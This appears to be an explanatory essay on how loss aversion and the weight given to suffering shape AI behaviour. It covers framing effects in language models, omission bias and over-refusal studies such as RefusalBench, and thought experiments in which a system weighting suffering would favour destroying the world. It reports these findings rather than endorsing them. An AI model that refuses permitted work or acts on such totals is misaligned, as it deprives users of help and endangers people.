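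Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the reward model gets some of its values from that base model rather than from the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared even when the preference data and training method were identical, and the researchers traced it to the base models. They didn't test gains against losses, but designers could do so by building reward models from two different base models and training both on the same ratings. If the two treat losses differently, the raters can't fully explain how the models weigh losses against gains.

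The same study uses a calculation that can show how post-training changed the model's response to the coin toss. It treats the change from one model to another as if a reward had caused it, and measures that reward by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, as KTO does. Suppose the base model accepts the $6-or-$5 toss 60% of the time and the post-trained model accepts it 30% of the time. The implied reward is log(0.3/0.6), or about −0.69, for accepting and log(0.7/0.4), or about +0.56, for refusing. Post-training therefore pushed the model towards refusing by about 1.25, on a scale that depends on the training settings. The designers would then fit λ and b₀ for both versions to see whether post-training added weight to losses or only made the model more reluctant to bet.

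## What the weight does to a system's behaviour

An assistant that gives losses 1.5 times the weight of gains refuses the coin toss that would win $6 or lose $5, and so costs its user 50 cents on average. The user would hardly notice that once, but the assistant applies the same weight to every decision, so small losses add up, and anyone who knows about the weight can exploit it. In a system powerful enough to shape the future, the weight on suffering could even determine whether the system favours having a future at all.

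### One hundred tosses

Suppose someone offers the user the same toss every day for 100 days. Judged singly, each toss still scores −0.75, so the assistant refuses all 100. Now treat the tosses as one bet. If she wins W of them, her total in dollars is

6W − 5(100 − W) = 11W − 500.

On average she wins 50 tosses and makes $50. She loses money overall only if she wins 45 or fewer, which has a probability of about 18%. To apply the same λ to the total, the assistant subtracts the extra weight on overall losses from the average:

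score = average total − (λ − 1) × average overall loss,

where the overall loss is zero whenever she comes out ahead. When she does lose overall, she loses about $30, so the average across all cases is about $5.46. The score is 50 − 0.5 × 5.46, or about 47, and the assistant accepts.

| Number of tosses | Average gain | Chance of an overall loss | Score if judged singly | Score if judged as a total |
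|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | 50% | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 2 | $1 | 25% | −1.50 | −0.25 |
| 4 | $2 | 31% | −3.00 | 0.25 |
| 10 | $5 | 38% | −7.50 | 2.56 |
| 100 | $50 | 18% | −75.00 | 47.27 |

Four tosses are enough to change the decision. With 100 tosses, the assistant would refuse the whole series only if λ were above about 10, so the period over which it adds up results matters far more here than whether λ is 1.2 or 2.

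The right period depends on why losses weigh more for her. If each lost toss spoils her evening, the assistant has a reason to judge the tosses one at a time. If she only cares how much money she has at the end, it should judge the total.

Judging the total also leads to odd choices. If she is exactly level after 99 tosses, the last toss is the original bet again, and the assistant refuses it. If she is $22 ahead, it accepts, because she will finish ahead either way. If she is $22 behind, and the assistant also uses Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, each further dollar lost counts a little less than the one before. It would then chase her losses as a gambler might, risking about $26 for an even chance of winning back the $22, although that bet loses about $2 on average.

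Designers can prevent most of this by adding a limit on total losses that doesn't depend on λ. The user has about a 1 in 300 chance of finishing the 100 tosses more than $100 down, so a $100 limit would rarely interrupt the series.

### Losses and missed gains

A system with a λ above 1 also needs a rule for what counts as a loss, and other people may be able to control how that rule applies. Suppose a broker lets the user choose between a $6 bonus and not paying a $5 fee. If λ is 1.5 and the assistant counts the fee as a loss, avoiding it scores 7.5, which beats the bonus. If the broker calls the same $5 a discount, it scores 5 and the bonus wins. The $5 option leaves the user with the same balance under either description, $1 less than the bonus would. The broker can therefore control which offer the assistant accepts by calling the $5 a fee or a discount.

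Setting λ to 1 would fix this case but not every case like it. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to prefer the certain programme. When the same programme is described as letting 400 people die for certain, they tend to prefer the gamble.

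Their later value formula reproduces this reversal. If we count lives instead of dollars and ignore the adjustment of probabilities, saving 200 people has a value of 200^0.88, or about 106. The gamble's value is a third of 600^0.88, or about 93, so the certain programme wins. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the certain programme scores about −195λ and the gamble about −186λ, so the gamble wins. λ multiplies both scores, so it doesn't affect which is higher. The reversal comes from the change of reference point and the curve in the formula, so a designer who has measured a model's λ at 1 still has to test the model for framing effects.

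Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) ran such a test in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, using the disease problem and three similar ones about money, storm damage and wildfire. They worded each problem once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses, and told the models to answer directly. All six models chose the certain option less often under the loss wording. The gap was 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the certain option 84% of the time under the gain wording and 5% under the loss wording.

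The models could also request details about the two options before choosing. With four details, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o mini's stayed above 60. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so some of the improvement may only reflect a new reason to avoid it.

These results may not apply to reasoning models, which Ge and colleagues found were hardly affected by such wording. The 600-lives problem is also famous enough for a model to recognise. According to *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named the experiment. It then chose the certain option 99% of the time under gain wording and 38% under loss wording. The effect was even larger on invented problems, so the model wasn't just recalling the published percentages. It may have learned how people are supposed to behave in a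 framing experiment and done the same.

Wording can also affect a system in ways that don't show up in a test of its choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examined Jev, a decision model that reports a probability for each option. In one problem, Jev chose the certain option every time under gain wording and nearly every time under loss wording, but loss wording raised the probability it gave to the gamble by about 34 percentage points. A designer who fed those probabilities into another program could reintroduce the framing effect.

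Evidence from realistic questions matters more for an assistant that gives advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. It described the same odds either as a chance of success (gain wording), such as 60%, or as the matching chance of not succeeding (loss wording), such as 40%. The wording changed the models' advice in 32.4% of cases, but only 0.63% went from yes to no or the reverse. In most of the other changes, loss wording moved a model from uncertain to advising against acting, or from yes to uncertain. Loss wording affected the models' risk ratings more when success was unlikely.

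Someone who wants the user to turn down a treatment or an investment could therefore sway the model's advice somewhat by quoting the chance of failure. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple defence. They put the probability into one standard form before the model gave its advice, which cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7% in a smaller test. An assistant that handles money could similarly standardise outcomes by converting every offer into the user's final balance and measuring gains and losses from a reference point the user chose beforehand.

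### Inaction, caution and refusals

If the reference point is whatever will happen by default, a high λ makes a system tend to leave things as they are. Suppose option A is 6 units better than option B in one respect and 5 units worse in another. With a λ of 1.5, moving from B to A scores 6 − 7.5, or −1.5, so a system that starts with B keeps it. A system that starts with A also keeps it, because moving to B scores 5 − 9, or −4. Language models have a similar tendency, although it is harder to show that a high λ causes it.

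The best-known evidence comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared language models' responses to moral dilemmas with those of a representative sample of Americans. The models showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm allowed by doing nothing.

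404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates their job, which helps many people. The researchers could ask whether that person should quit or whether they should stay. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. Four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

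Cheung and colleagues found a separate bias towards answering "no". They asked about everyday conflicts in two ways, such as whether someone was wrong to do something and whether they would be wrong not to. People's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no", and the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning a model to behave well introduces or strengthens these biases.

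*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend could kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both when asked whether the driver should give the instruction and when asked whether the driver should object would let the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so its answers don't express a view about what is best for the deer. Eight models favoured inaction in both versions of a pair at rates from 6% to 55%. In an additional test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 17.9% of pairs. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's rate, for example, fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11%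 with 70 billion.

The researchers chose pairs that were likely to produce this pattern, so the rates would be lower on ordinary dilemmas. More seriously, "no" always meant inaction, so a model that tends to answer "no" to any question would get the same score as one that is biased against acting.

Lee and colleagues also found that a correction can go too far. Asking models to reason step by step cut the average rate of inaction in both versions from 30% to 14%. But the rate of acting in both versions rose from 6% to 14%, so some models only replaced one inconsistency with another. Asking them to argue against their first answer increased the inaction.

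Loss aversion could produce all this, but nobody has shown that it does. According to *CogBias* (2026), psychologists have linked people's preference for the status quo to loss aversion, and experiments have separated that preference from omission bias. A model might also avoid acting because its training discouraged it from causing harm, which is closer to a harm penalty than to a λ. To test for loss aversion, researchers would have to vary the sizes of the gains and losses while keeping the default fixed.

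There is stronger evidence that training can cause caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, fine-tuned five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, such as declining to explain how to make a bomb. The models then took fewer financial risks, although the examples were not about investing. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The models remained cautious even when the researchers told them to enjoy risk. A moderate amount of fine-tuning improved forecasts of how much companies would invest, but too much made the forecasts too low.

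These tests measure general caution, and only some of it could be loss aversion. In one task, a model decides how much of $10 to put into a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Each dollar bet earns about 15 cents on average, but a model with a λ above about 1.23 should still invest nothing. Another task offers 28 for certain or an even chance of 12 or 60. If the model counts from zero, neither outcome of the bet is a loss. If it counts from 28, loss aversion would make it refuse the bet only if its λ were above 2. A model that became equally cautious in both tasks would probably have a general dislike of risk, so lowering its λ would be the wrong fix.

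*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that the base model matched people's behaviour better in almost every case. This makes it less likely that the extra caution of fine-tuned models is a closer copy of the human asymmetry, although the comparison covered human behaviour in general rather than loss aversion in particular.

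The link between this weight and a system's behaviour is weakest for refusals of harmless requests. A developer can have good reason to make a model refuse some of these without giving harm any extra weight, just as an animal can have good reason to flee from a noise that is probably harmless. A designer can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether the model overweights harm or is reacting sensibly to a small chance of something terrible.

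Refusals are fairly rare on everyday requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested three open-weight models on 100,000 prompts from real conversations and found refusal rates between 2.3% and 4.3%. Some of those prompts may have been harmful. Beam refused more often when a harmless request touched on a sensitive subject.

Biology is one such subject. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein research, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The requests came in sets of three that differed mainly in how dangerous the protein was, so some refusals may have been justified. But Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at separating risky requests from safe ones, and no better at catching the most dangerous. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, so Weidener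 and colleagues attribute them to how Anthropic provides access to its models, not to the models' case-by-case reasoning. Retraining such a model to give less weight to harm might therefore not stop the refusals.

### When suffering counts for much more

An overcautious financial assistant wastes its user's money, but a powerful system that gives suffering too much weight could do far more harm. In the 1940s, the philosopher Karl Popper suggested that public policy should aim to reduce suffering rather than maximise happiness. R. N. Smart replied in 1958 that a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would then have a duty to use it, because nobody would ever suffer again.

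Smart's reply is aimed at a view on which only suffering counts, but a finite w can lead to the same place. A world is better than nothing, on this way of adding up, if

happiness − w × suffering > 0,

so the threshold for w is the amount of happiness divided by the amount of suffering. A world with ten times as much happiness as suffering passes at any w below 10.

The threshold for the actual world may be much lower. In the survey by Killingsworth, Stewart and Greene, people's bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of their good ones. If we treat those figures as amounts of suffering and happiness, the threshold is about 1/0.6, or 1.7. A system with a w of 2, which many people would call moderate, would rate the lives of these fairly wealthy participants as worse than nothing on average. The survey left out animals and probably missed most extreme pain, and including them could lower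 the threshold further.

But if participants were judging how much good it would take to make up for their bad moments, the 60% already includes any extra weight they give to suffering, and a w of 2 would count that weight twice.

A system that adopted people's answers to questions about creating new worlds would be very reluctant to create one. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes a pilot study in which 172 people said under what conditions they would press a button to create a world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. Taken literally, that ratio implies a w of 100 if the two kinds of life are equally intense, but it probably also reflects some reluctance to press the button at all.

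In another study by the same researchers, participants preferred a population of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but on average preferred 1 billion to 10 billion. When the people were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller population, and more strongly as the numbers grew. They may have been thinking of overcrowding, although the researchers told them it would not be a problem.

A system that learned this pattern could approve of a small world and oppose a larger one with the same mix of lives. Suppose it caps the total value of happiness at that of 10 billion happy people but adds up suffering without limit, and 1% of people are as unhappy as the rest are happy. With a w of 1, a world of 1 billion people scores well above zero, but a world of more than 1 trillion scores below zero because the suffering of the unhappy 1% exceeds the cap on happiness. Testing the system on small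 populations would not reveal this.

In *The World Destruction Argument* (2019), Knutsson answers Smart's objection by pointing out that rival views have a similar problem. If the aim is to maximise happiness minus suffering, weighted equally, a system should kill everyone whenever it could replace them with enough happier beings. Defenders of that view can reply that killing people has bad side effects or that the plan might fail, but people who give suffering priority can say the same.

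This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the objection favours a w of 1, but it doesn't make either kind of system safe. Both would destroy the world under some conditions because both treat people's lives only as amounts of happiness and suffering, whatever the value of w. The argument that Mogensen sets out reaches a similar conclusion from general principles, without using w. Designers therefore need a separate rule that no total can override, forbidding the system to kill people or take control of their future. They should also check for milder forms of this behaviour, since a system forbidden to kill could still discourage people from having children or obstruct plans to settle other planets.

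### When suffering counts the same

A system with a w of 1 can fail in the opposite direction, because enough tiny pleasures can outweigh torture in its totals. Suppose it can create artificial minds by one of two methods. The first produces 1 million minds that each feel a mild pleasure worth 1 unit. The second produces 2 million of them but leaves another 500 in agony, at −1,000 units each. The totals are

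first method: 1,000,000

second method: 2,000,000 − w × 500,000.

With a w of 1, the second method scores half a million units higher than the first. With any w above 2, the first method scores higher. But if the second method produced 10 million happy minds, it would score higher at any w below 18. A system that can create minds easily may be able to produce enough pleasure to outweigh the pain even when w is high, so designers who think that nothing could justify the 500 minds in agony should add a limit that rules them out.

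Lukas Gloor, who studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale, argues that a future has to meet fewer conditions to be bad than to be good. Many people would want a good future to contain freedom, variety and real relationships. A bad future can consist of the same miserable experience repeated in minds that have no company and no choices, and the lack of freedom and company may make it worse.

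Suppose a computer could run either 1,000 copies of a single mind in agony or 10 people living full lives together, and each person is as happy as each copy is miserable. With a w of 1, the worst use of the computer is 100 times as bad as the best use is good. A symmetric system should therefore take great care to prevent the bad outcome. Raising w because of Gloor's argument would count that argument twice, since the totals already include it.

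One objection is that good things have equally complicated opposites, such as hostility for friendship. But a future can be bad without hostility, because nearly everyone agrees that extreme pain is terrible by itself. Fewer people agree that simple pleasure is wonderful by itself. For instance, many think that happiness is worth less if it depends on a false belief that someone loves you, while few would say that agony matters less because it depends on a false belief.

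Gloor's argument has little force for someone who thinks that only felt pleasure and pain matter. On that view, 1,000 copies of a mind in simple bliss would be as good as 1,000 copies in agony are bad. Christiano's account of evolution also gives some reason to doubt our dislike of repetitive pleasure, since boredom may have evolved to stop animals from settling for easy rewards. A designer who wants the system to respect what people value should still take Gloor's argument seriously, because most people want more than bliss.

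The argument also compares only the best and worst possible futures, but a system has to consider how likely each is. People will presumably try to bring about very good futures and avoid very bad ones. In the example above, the two would balance if the good future were 100 times as likely. Nobody knows the real ratio, and a system that ignored the worst outcomes because they seemed improbable would be assuming it knew the ratio.

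### Signs that the weight is wrong

Each sign below can have more than one cause, so the last column suggests a way to check.

| Problem | Warning sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| λ too high | The assistant refuses the 100 tosses even as a single package | Ask in a form where "yes" means refusing; a habit of saying "no" looks the same |
| λ too high | It keeps whichever option is the default, even after the default changes | Vary the size of the gains and losses and see whether it ever switches |
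| w too high | The system rates a world as worse than nothing although most people in it are glad to be alive | Look for an earlier stage that had already given suffering extra weight |
| λ too low | The assistant accepts an even chance of winning $6 or losing $8 | Repeat the bet with other sums; if it accepts those too, its λ is probably below 0.75 |
| Too little ordinary caution | It accepts a bet that could cost the user most of her savings | Offer the same bet at a hundredth of the size, which it should accept if the odds are good |
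| w too low, or no limit on trade-offs | The system allows agony in return for many mild pleasures | Increase the number of pleasures; if a higher w only delays the trade, add a limit |
| Wrong reference point | The assistant's choice changes when a fee becomes a lost discount | Describe both offers by the user's final balance |
| Wrong reference point | It refuses every toss singly but accepts the series | Ask the user over what period she counts her gains and losses |
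| Wrong reference point | It takes bigger risks after a run of losses | Start a new test from the same balance without mentioning the earlier losses |
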